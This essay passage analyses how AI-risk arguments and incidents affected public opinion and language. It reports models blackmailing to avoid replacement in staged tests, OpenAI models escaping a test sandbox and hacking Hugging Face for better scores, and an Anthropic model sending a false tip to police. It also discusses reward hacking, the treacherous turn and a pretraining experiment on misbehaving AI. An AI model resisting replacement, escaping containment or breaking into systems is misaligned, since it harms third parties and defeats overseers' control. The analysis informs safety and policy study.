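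Critics objected to the staging, because the researchers had written the emails and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. That July, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were too ready to see human motives. Anthropic itself said that the scenarios were artificial and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

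The nearest poll came about a week after the June publication. YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37% in March. The poll's margin of error was about 4 percentage points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so the rise of 6 points is barely larger than chance could produce.

Other worries rose by about as much. Between March and June, the share of people who were very concerned rose five points each for deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact. A blackmail test is no particular reason to worry about human creativity, so Americans seem to have become gloomier about AI in general. This had started before the tests. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to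 40% in March and 47% in June.

At 43%, concern had also only returned to its November 2023 level. Trippenbach and colleagues did not identify a peak in searches about extinction linked to the blackmail tests either. The tests gave writers a memorable example, but the data on public opinion show little effect.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. News organizations around the world covered the lawsuit, often through his parents' account of reading his conversations with ChatGPT. Most people therefore learned of his death four months later, from coverage that included the company's name and the family's evidence.

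Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply that August. Earlier peaks had followed news of the deaths of a man in Belgium in 2023 and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in 2024. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, also rose that August. The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 had hardly affected searches for "AI extinction".

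Google does not publish the number of searches behind these charts. It sets the highest point of any term in the comparison to 100 and scales everything else to match. A term that never rises above 4 on a chart where "AI suicide" reaches 100 would itself reach 100 on a chart of its own. The data are therefore good for comparing terms, but a rise from almost nothing can look dramatic or invisible depending on what else is on the chart.

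The timing is also uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute a small rise in searches for "AI extinction" to the news about suicide, but in one place they date the rise to mid-August, before the lawsuit. Other news could have prompted some of the searches for regulation, since Colorado's legislature voted to delay the state's AI law in the same week. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political activity.

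Still, officials responded quickly to the specific harm. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the reaction to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, and add that any parent can imagine losing a child. But parents were already worried before they heard of Raine. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, 52% of parents were concerned about their children making friends with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship with one. The lawsuit gave people a specific case of something they already feared. It had nothing to do with superintelligence, and people could understand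 it without a theory of agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had reported the attack to the local police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, and broke in to obtain information that improved their scores.

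*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported in *Time* that observers considered the OpenAI incident the first real instance of "something researchers have long worried about". Many called it a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who had once interviewed academics about AI safety and now ran the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain these. The day after the disclosure, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in the *Washington Examiner* that the attack had led to calls for regulation.

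OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. According to Booth, the reporting laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The public record of incidents therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose, and a sudden run of reports may reflect greater openness as well as more dangerous AI.

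The clearest response in Washington came seven weeks later, on 10 September, when the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of the technical report it had published in late August. In his letter, he promised to examine the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

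Those allegations were very recent. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Hawley cited these warnings in his letter. Sanders and Casar had also just announced their bill to ban superintelligence. The attack gave Hawley something to investigate, but two insiders making an old and extreme claim seem to have influenced when he investigated it.

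### What the polls of September 2026 can show

Polls from before and after the attack asked different questions, so comparing them can exaggerate its effect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, based on a poll of 3,008 that ended on 3 June, six weeks before the attack. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a much higher figure. By the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely, so these results do not show a rise from 27% to 73%.

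Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the attack. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, almost the same as in March. An attack on a technology company may not change what people expect in their daily lives, so the question is a poor measure of the incident's effect on opinion. Still, the stable results suggest that confidence in AI did not collapse generally.

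Some worries were already growing before July. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

The timing of the September polls makes it hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented its poll as coming after warnings from people in the industry. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also referred to a series of warnings that week, and neither summary mentions Hugging Face.

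CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University asked people which concerned them more, two months after an AI system had attacked a company without orders, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Opinion also differed by party. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If Birkland is right about Three Mile Island, such a gap could make it harder to turn concern into law, although senators from both parties had responded to the attack.

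### The October disclosures

The next disclosure came on 9 October, less than three months after OpenAI's, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one of its models had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

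The false tip had no effect on public opinion for those two months because it looked like any other junk message. It became an AI incident only when Anthropic explained where it had come from.

These disclosures test whether attention lasts. If alarm fades as Downs described, a second company's minor incidents should attract less interest than the attack on Hugging Face. If experience accumulates, these incidents should add to it, because they show that the problem is not confined to one laboratory. People may also go numb, as *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* suggests based on the COVID-19 pandemic, with its flood of information, misinformation and political conflict.

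A poll published the day before the disclosures provides a baseline. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Repeating those questions would show whether concern had lasted, but not whether Anthropic's news was the reason.

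Politicians were still interested at the start of December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency. But he had been campaigning against AI companies since March, before either company's disclosures, so his speech is weak evidence of how long an incident holds attention. Better evidence would be interest from politicians who had ignored the subject until July, or a rise in the number of voters who consider AI a top issue. In the June poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and Jain found that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

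### One open question, asked five times

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest record of what people say about AI and extinction without a prompt. Each time, it asks about 300 American adults to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts anyone who names AI as aware of the risk. It uses the same open question in its tests of news items. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result, from 2026, and the earlier ones.

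| Survey | Share who named AI | Change in points | Margin of error for the change | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 4.7 | Bing's chatbot, GPT-4, the pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 5.5 | The extinction statement, the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 6.3 | The blackmail tests, the Raine lawsuit, *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
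| 2026 | 34% | +10 | 7.2 | The attack on Hugging Face |

The margins assume random samples of 300. For the last change, the calculation is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.072,

or 7.2 points. Every rise except the one between April 2023 and April 2024 is therefore larger than chance would usually produce.

That small rise covers the year in which hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, world leaders quoted it and Britain held a summit. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the week of the summit, found similarly little change in Britain. Only 18% of Britons said AI first made them think of a risk to human survival, essentially the same as in an earlier poll, while 50% first thought of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

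The faster rises in awareness match the timing of incidents better, but not closely. The 5-point rise in early 2023 came after Bing's chatbot, but also within months of ChatGPT's release. The 9-point rise up to December 2025 took place over 20 months that included a bestselling book and a widely read scenario about extinction. By the end of that period, before the attack on Hugging Face, awareness had risen by 17 of the 27 points it gained over the whole series.

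Otto Barten of the Observatory wrote in December 2025 that awareness was "robustly rising", but he still thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely. The 2026 post attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage. It also warns that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. The trend is more reliable than the level because careless answers should affect every survey about equally.

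### Did events persuade people, or did arguments explain the events?

Events may have persuaded people whom arguments could not. Awareness grew quickly in the year of the Hugging Face attack and least in the year of statements and summits. Engagious found that an account of the attack persuaded conservatives in its focus groups who had been unmoved by famous names. Nationally, however, the share of conservatives worried about extinction was no higher in 2026 than in 2023. The two findings may be compatible, because many conservatives may not have heard of the attack. Most people in the focus groups had not until Engagious told them about it.

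Another reading is that the older arguments gave people the terms to understand the events. The attack on Hugging Face is unusually informative because people described it twice. For five days, they treated it as a cyberattack and a matter for the police. Then OpenAI revealed that no person had ordered it, and reporters could immediately describe it as the loss of control that researchers had been predicting for years. Without those predictions, they might have reported the same facts as a story about a careless company. But the known facts had also changed, since nobody had known until then that the attacker was an AI model acting without instructions.

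The older arguments supplied an explanation as well as a label. In 2008, Omohundro had said that a chess robot would break into other machines because this would help it play chess. In 2026, AI models broke into another company's systems because this would help them score well on a test. News reports gave that reason, a kind of explanation most stories about Bostrom's book had left out, so readers did not have to imagine any hatred of humanity. The incident makes Omohundro's general claim much easier to understand but doesn't prove it, since the models were taking a test of hacking and one case can't establish what advanced AI of any design would do.

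The influence of the arguments is even clearer in the blackmail tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for resistance to replacement because earlier writers had predicted it. The Raine lawsuit, by contrast, prompted online searches and official action without relying on the founding texts, but that action concerned children and chatbots.

Birkland (2018) describes how both readings could be right. An event can give advocates "the rhetorical devices they need" to make an existing argument more effective. Birkland thought this appealing idea needed careful examination, and an experiment could provide that for AI. Suppose 40% of people who read nothing are worried about loss of control, compared with 42% of those who read the argument and 46% of those who read about the attack. If the effects add up, 48% of people who read both should be worried. If the figure is 56%, the argument and the event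 have reinforced each other, and neither reading is complete.

### Ordinary security failures

Some experts thought the attack could be explained without new theory. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the sealed environments companies use for tests are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's had never been fully cut off. Khlaaf used to audit the safety of systems inside nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. On this view, OpenAI failed to isolate its test environment, and the sensible response is to isolate such environments better.

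Khlaaf is right that stronger containment was the most readily available remedy, and an engineer who had never heard of instrumental convergence could have recommended it. But poor security explains how the models were able to get out, not why they tried. An ordinary program doesn't leave its environment just because the environment is unsecured. These models treated the limits of the test as an obstacle to a better score, the kind of behaviour that Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking in 2016. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit, agreed that companies should strengthen containment but thought that even the best practices might eventually fail.

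The disagreement affects what counts as progress. If the problem is security, a year without escapes means that companies have fixed it. But if the problem is also what the models try to do, such a year may only mean that security measures stopped them.

Another weakness of concern that depends on incidents is that people tend to ask for protection against whatever has just happened. After the Raine lawsuit, officials asked about children and companion chatbots. After the Hugging Face incident, senators asked about hacking and disclosure. These are reasonable questions, but DeLeo and colleagues point out that passing a new law after a disaster does not prove that a government has learned from it. Many such laws only put more money into existing institutions.

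Bostrom's treacherous turn is the hardest case for this approach. A machine that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending would produce no warning shot, and people would take its good record as evidence of safety. Preparing for it requires reasoning about something that has not happened, as the early writers did.

Trippenbach and colleagues mention an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed how Americans thought about a full nuclear war that nobody had experienced. They answer that viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The attack on Hugging Face caused no destruction on that scale, so anyone who used it to argue about extinction still had to persuade people to imagine a far larger disaster.

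## How the field's phrases were repeated and changed

Many people who have never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky know the paperclip story and the word "superintelligence", though often in a sense neither author intended. The conclusion spread more widely than the reasons for it. When Anthis and colleagues sorted the language of AI tweets from 2018 to early 2023 into topics, the terms closest to the topic they labelled existential risk were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", none of which is about a machine's goals.

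### Two paperclip machines

The earliest known mention of a paperclip machine is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He described hostile AI as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden less than five months later. He must have written the paper some time before that, so the dates don't show who thought of it first.

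In Bostrom's version, the programmers "make a big mistake" in designing the machine's goals. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast interview published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said he had instead meant a machine that ends up with a more or less random goal, one best satisfied by "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip". He complained that retelling had turned this into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. He said that the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, and that the people at Google were "not dumb enough to build an AI and tell it to make paperclips".

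Researchers now call these two failures outer and inner misalignment. In an outer failure, people give the machine the wrong goal. In an inner failure, they choose a reasonable goal, but training leaves the machine with a different one that happened to produce good behaviour in the laboratory. Choosing the goal more carefully could prevent the first failure but not the second.

The surviving record doesn't support Yudkowsky's complaint very well. He didn't mention molecules in his 2003 message, and Bostrom was already blaming the programmers that summer. In February 2023, Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message with the version he remembered, and nobody seems to have claimed it. Editors of an AI safety wiki still accepted his version and renamed its entry, now Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The edit history on LessWrong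 Wiki shows that they also changed the idea's stated origin from conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom to Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts.

The choice of a paperclip probably encouraged the factory version. Paperclips are products that somebody orders, so a reader who pictures one will easily imagine a factory and an order too. The term "squiggle" avoids this misreading, but a squiggle is much harder to picture, and the term has hardly spread beyond specialists.

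Both versions depend on the orthogonality thesis, and Yudkowsky told Harris that listeners tend to resist it in one of two ways. Some respect intelligence and can't see why anything so clever would want paperclips. Others think of computers as mindless and can believe that one would make paperclips, but not that it would be powerful. Yudkowsky answered the first group by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show whether anyone is likely to build one.

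### The game and the strawberry fields

In October 2017, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player acts as an AI. VICE's *this game about paperclips will make you ponder the apocalypse* described the AI as a machine that, "once tasked with making paperclips", turns the whole universe into them.

The game therefore starts from an order to make paperclips and leaves out the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. But it preserves instrumental convergence better than most news stories did. The player buys computing power because it helps to make paperclips, and cures cancer because this makes humans trust the machine with more. Once the machine is strong enough, it releases hypnotic drones and no longer needs anyone's trust. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and players carry it out without hating anybody. Because Lantz wrote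 the rules to make the plan work, the game can make the reasoning clear but can't show that a real machine would succeed.

Two months later, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied a similar story to business in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine could be so clever and yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He then realized that machines without such insight already existed, and that "we just call them corporations". He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", a line that Salon (2017) quoted.

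This reading leaves out the premise that the machine is far more capable than people. In 2003, Bostrom had excluded corporations from his definition of superintelligence because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person can. For example, he pointed out that you cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A corporation also depends on employees who can resign or talk to reporters, and a court can dissolve it. These checks might not work on the machine in the thought experiment.

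The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the resemblance. His example was Facebook, whose employees know that people value time with their friends offline, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected that a resemblance can't refute anything. Calling the Pentagon's budget the real black hole, for example, gives astronomers no evidence about whether black holes exist. He also disputed that the fear came from Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky, as far as Alexander could recall, was living in Chicago.

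Chiang's one argument about the machines themselves was that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems nobody can follow. One of Alexander's readers gave the standard reply, instrumental convergence, in the comments. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them if it turned people's atoms into extra computing power.

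Chiang's comparison holds up well as a criticism of business. A company that maximizes clicks or quarterly profit can do a lot of damage without wishing anyone harm. Economists were less impressed, and *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) called the essay "an incoherent mess". The novelist Charles Stross made the same comparison at about the same time, calling corporations "slow AI", but he used it to look for clues in their history about how faster AI might behave. That use is compatible with Bostrom's argument and adds some real cases to it.

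### Paperclips in politics and the press

Chiang later broadened the claim. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him telling the podcast host Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Some writers on the left think that fears of AI and fears of capitalism are both justified. In a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, presented online as *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, Garrison Lovely complains that the left isn't seriously engaging with AI. To explain the danger, Lovely borrowed Stephen Hawking's example of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who might flood an anthill without hating ants. The example supplies the missing motive, and it is one that readers already recognize.

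By 2023, a paperclip alone could convey the warning. That year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an Anthropic employee had sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo to the company's offices. The joke relied on everyone there knowing the thought experiment. It implied that OpenAI was reckless without making any argument about an AI's goals.

People telling the story to general audiences often emphasize its ending. In an episode of the series *Good Robot* on The TED AI Show, the journalist Julia Longoria described a galaxy in which everyone has "either been destroyed or been transformed into paperclips". Specialists also commonly tell the factory version. In the blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, introduces it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI with a single objective. Arun includes the machine's reasons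 for acquiring resources and resisting the off switch, so this version is a sound illustration of instrumental convergence and of the mistake Bostrom described in 2003, though not of the problem that worried Yudkowsky in 2018.

Attempts to correct the story can go too far. A LessWrong post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, criticizes the "bastardized version" and explains that nobody knows how to give an AI the values they want. It concludes that even the most carefully worded request for ten paperclips would end in "a massacre". People now give AI agents small, limited tasks every day, and the agents usually just do them. The post omits a condition of Bostrom's argument, which was about a machine powerful enough to overcome all resistance.

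In January 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that a superintelligence might seek resources and protection from shutdown. The paperclip example was meant to illustrate this argument, but the peer made it without mentioning paperclips.

### Superintelligence as a product

"Superintelligence" originally had a fairly strict definition, but it now has several meanings, depending on what the speaker wants to do about it.

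| Date | Who used it | What it meant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bostrom | An intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field | To define a subject of study |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | A personal assistant that helps people achieve their goals and "be a better friend" | To describe a future product |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute | AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | To call for a prohibition |
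| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | To write a ban |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | Artificial intelligence in general | To describe a race with China |

Meta put its AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, a month before Zuckerberg published his letter, "Personal Superintelligence". The letter mentions "novel safety concerns" but presents superintelligence as something that would serve each user's own aims. Bostrom's central concern was whether it would. In 2003 he warned against thinking of a general superintelligence as "a mere tool", since it could make plans of its own. Zuckerberg may turn out to be right, but by calling superintelligence "personal" he assumes that it will serve its users, which the original term was meant to raise as a question.

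The threshold for superintelligence also fell. A system that equalled a competent lawyer, doctor and programmer might count as superintelligent under the 2026 bill but would fall far short of Bostrom's definition. A lower threshold is easier to defend in a law, because regulators would want to act before a machine outclassed everyone. It also means a company and a senator can disagree about superintelligence while thinking of different machines. Trump's usage includes the chatbots people already have on their phones.

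### Are the warnings advertising?

Once companies were selling superintelligence, people had more reason to suspect the warnings. Critics say that executives like to talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and therefore worth buying or investing in. They often cite OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The decision brought a lot of publicity to a model whose text often became incoherent. OpenAI released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

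In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Grba extends the charge to research institutes, arguing that "corporate-leaning institutes" that study AI hazards help the industry spread speculation, which eager media coverage then makes more sensational. Grba points out that studies of existential risk attracted money from the technology sector in the first two decades of this century. That funding is a fair reason to look closely at the work, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions are wrong.

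The usual reply is that the early writers had no chatbot to sell. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about paperclips in 2003. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Altman's 2015 blog post about the danger of AI also came some months before OpenAI.

This shows that companies didn't invent the warnings, but it doesn't explain why they repeat them, since an old and sincere idea can still make good advertising. The warnings may also have helped create the companies that critics accuse of exploiting them. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the development of general AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

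In 2017, Chiang considered whether talk of superintelligence was a ploy to distract people from what Google and Facebook did with their data. He decided it probably wasn't, because if it were, Zuckerberg would have been giving the loudest warnings, and Zuckerberg was quite relaxed about AI. Zuckerberg's later letter promotes superintelligence with barely a word about danger. This is further evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because it shows that an executive can make a product sound powerful without mentioning extinction.

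Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is a critic of the AI companies. The day after Anthropic employees warned in September 2026 that AI might kill billions of people, he published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which denied that the companies could build superintelligence at all. He allowed that OpenAI's hopes of going public might have influenced the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But conversations with people connected to the companies had persuaded him that belief in "futurist ideas" explained more of the companies' reckless behaviour than money did. This evidence is second-hand, but it carries some weight because it comes from a critic. It is also hard to see how employees would promote a product by telling the public that their employer is gambling with people's lives.

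The charge of marketing is probably partly true of some announcements, plausibly including the GPT-2 release, but it doesn't explain where the arguments came from.

### Doomers, p(doom) and TESCREAL

Chiang called the people giving these warnings "doomsayers". By 2023, the usual word was "doomer", which earlier in the century had described people who expected civilization to collapse when oil ran short. People who favour faster AI development, including the researcher Yann LeCun and many technology investors, use it most. In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The label is useful to opponents because it makes a forecast sound like a personality trait. It also blurs differences, since it can cover both Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% and wants more safety tests.

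"P(doom)" comes from the worried side. It borrows the notation for a probability and means someone's estimate of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. It started as half a joke among researchers and readers of sites such as LessWrong, then reached newspapers in 2023 as journalists began asking executives for their number. A number is easy to quote and compare, but people often leave out what it measures. Suppose that someone sees a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. That person could honestly answer 40%, or

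0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

which is 20%. Someone else might include permanent loss of control without any deaths, or count only the next ten years. The peer who quoted the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive gave the Lords a precise-sounding figure for an event that the people who use the term define in different ways. P(doom) has the form of mathematics, but it is often vaguer than Bostrom's prose.

The third label, "TESCREAL", comes from critics who think people worried about AI and people enthusiastic about it have too much in common. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it as an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that these movements overlap, have roots in eugenics, and motivate the effort to build general AI.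 Grba describes a similar "techno-utopian complex" made up of transhumanism, longtermism and the view that morality means maximizing total welfare.

Good evidence supports some of the overlap. Yudkowsky first wrote about paperclips on a mailing list for extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and Bostrom looked forward to indefinite lifespans in his 2003 paper. The acronym is less accurate as a description of a group with shared aims, because it includes both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who are racing to build it. Like "doomer", it directs attention to the kind of person who makes the argument, which has no bearing on whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

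### From future agents to polite chatbots

The term "alignment" changed with less notice, mostly among specialists. Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI". By the end of 2014, his institute was writing about how to align superintelligence with human interests. In the 2018 interview with Harris, he described the problem as the technical difficulty of getting an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and act on it in the real world. He had in mind an AI that could outwit the people who built it.

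In January 2022, OpenAI published a post titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions". OpenAI had paid people to write good answers and rank a model's attempts, then trained the model to produce answers like the ones those people preferred. People liked the answers from a model trained this way better than those from an ordinary model, even though it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the ordinary model had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same general method to train ChatGPT, and "alignment" became a common name for training a chatbot to be helpful and polite and to refuse dangerous requests.

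This is a legitimate use of the word, because a model that ignores its instructions isn't doing what its designers intend. But it leaves out the possibility that a system might behave well only because it is being trained or watched. A polite chatbot is aligned in the new sense, but we can learn little about the old problem from its politeness. OpenAI soon needed another word, and in July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, but disbanded it within a year.

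### When the warnings become training data

Language models learn from text that includes Bostrom's papers, scripts about HAL 9000 and arguments about paperclips. Some researchers therefore worry that models might learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model on documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat on its tasks, but didn't demonstrate it, could make the model cheat more. Later training removed the worst of the behaviour.

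Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The four models differed in what they read about AI:

- The first read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines.
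- The third read ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehaved.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems faced the same temptations and behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor had to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The first set of scenarios was drawn from articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The second set was drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

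| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Added good examples | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the second set of questions. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Both 45% and 51% are close to the 50% a model would score by guessing. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to warnings about extinction rather than films or news.

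Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose early training included good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

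The chatbot training also made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the good examples, which were about deception and seeking power, and the standard safety data, which mostly taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests. The two sets of training data matched the old and new meanings of "alignment," and training on one didn't reliably help with the other.

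The experiment measured effects on models, not readers, so it doesn't show whether the early texts persuaded anyone. Because Tice and colleagues did not compare abstract documents with concrete ones, it also can't show which style influences a model more. The models were small by current standards and chose between two written answers rather than acting in the world. The results give little support for ending the publication of warnings, since adding stories about well-behaved machines worked much better than removing stories about dangerous ones.
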